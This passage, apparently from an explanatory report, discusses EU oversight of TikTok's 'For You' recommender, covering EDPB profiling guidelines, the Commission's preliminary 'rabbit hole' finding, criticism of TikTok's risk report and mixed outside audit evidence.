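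The EDPB (2026) received 33 responses to its public consultation, 18 of them from businesses and their associations, and reports that these focused strongly on the GDPR's article on automated decisions, among other topics. The guidelines also say that platforms should present feeds with and without profiling equally, and should stop collecting data for profiling while a user has chosen the feed without it. An outsider can check the first requirement by looking at the screen, but checking the second requires access to the company's systems.

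The European Commission's most recent action against TikTok concerns the effects of its recommendations. On November 6, 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* its preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission has not yet made a final decision. Better explanations would not answer its objection, since "We recommended this because you watched nine similar videos" could be completely faithful and still describe exactly what the Commission is worried about.

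Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) argues that TikTok's risk report measures the wrong things. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that are harmless in a single video but may harm people who see them repeatedly. The report cites removals of videos that broke TikTok's rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the remaining risk is moderate. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether it works. The report also counts how many people use feed controls, but not what the controls do. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with "Not interested" is closer to the evidence Isola thinks is missing, because it measures what accounts are shown afterwards.

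Outside evidence on rabbit holes is mixed. Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *ClipMind*, found that TikTok recommended more and more similar videos to accounts interested in mainstream topics such as food and beauty care. They found no evidence of rabbit holes of extreme content for war and mental health. This doesn't directly contradict the Commission, whose complaint covers repetition as well as increasingly extreme videos. A user could see hundreds of videos about loneliness, none of them extreme. To settle the matter, auditors would have to measure how often and for how long such videos recur, and repeat the measurement whenever TikTok changes its recommender.
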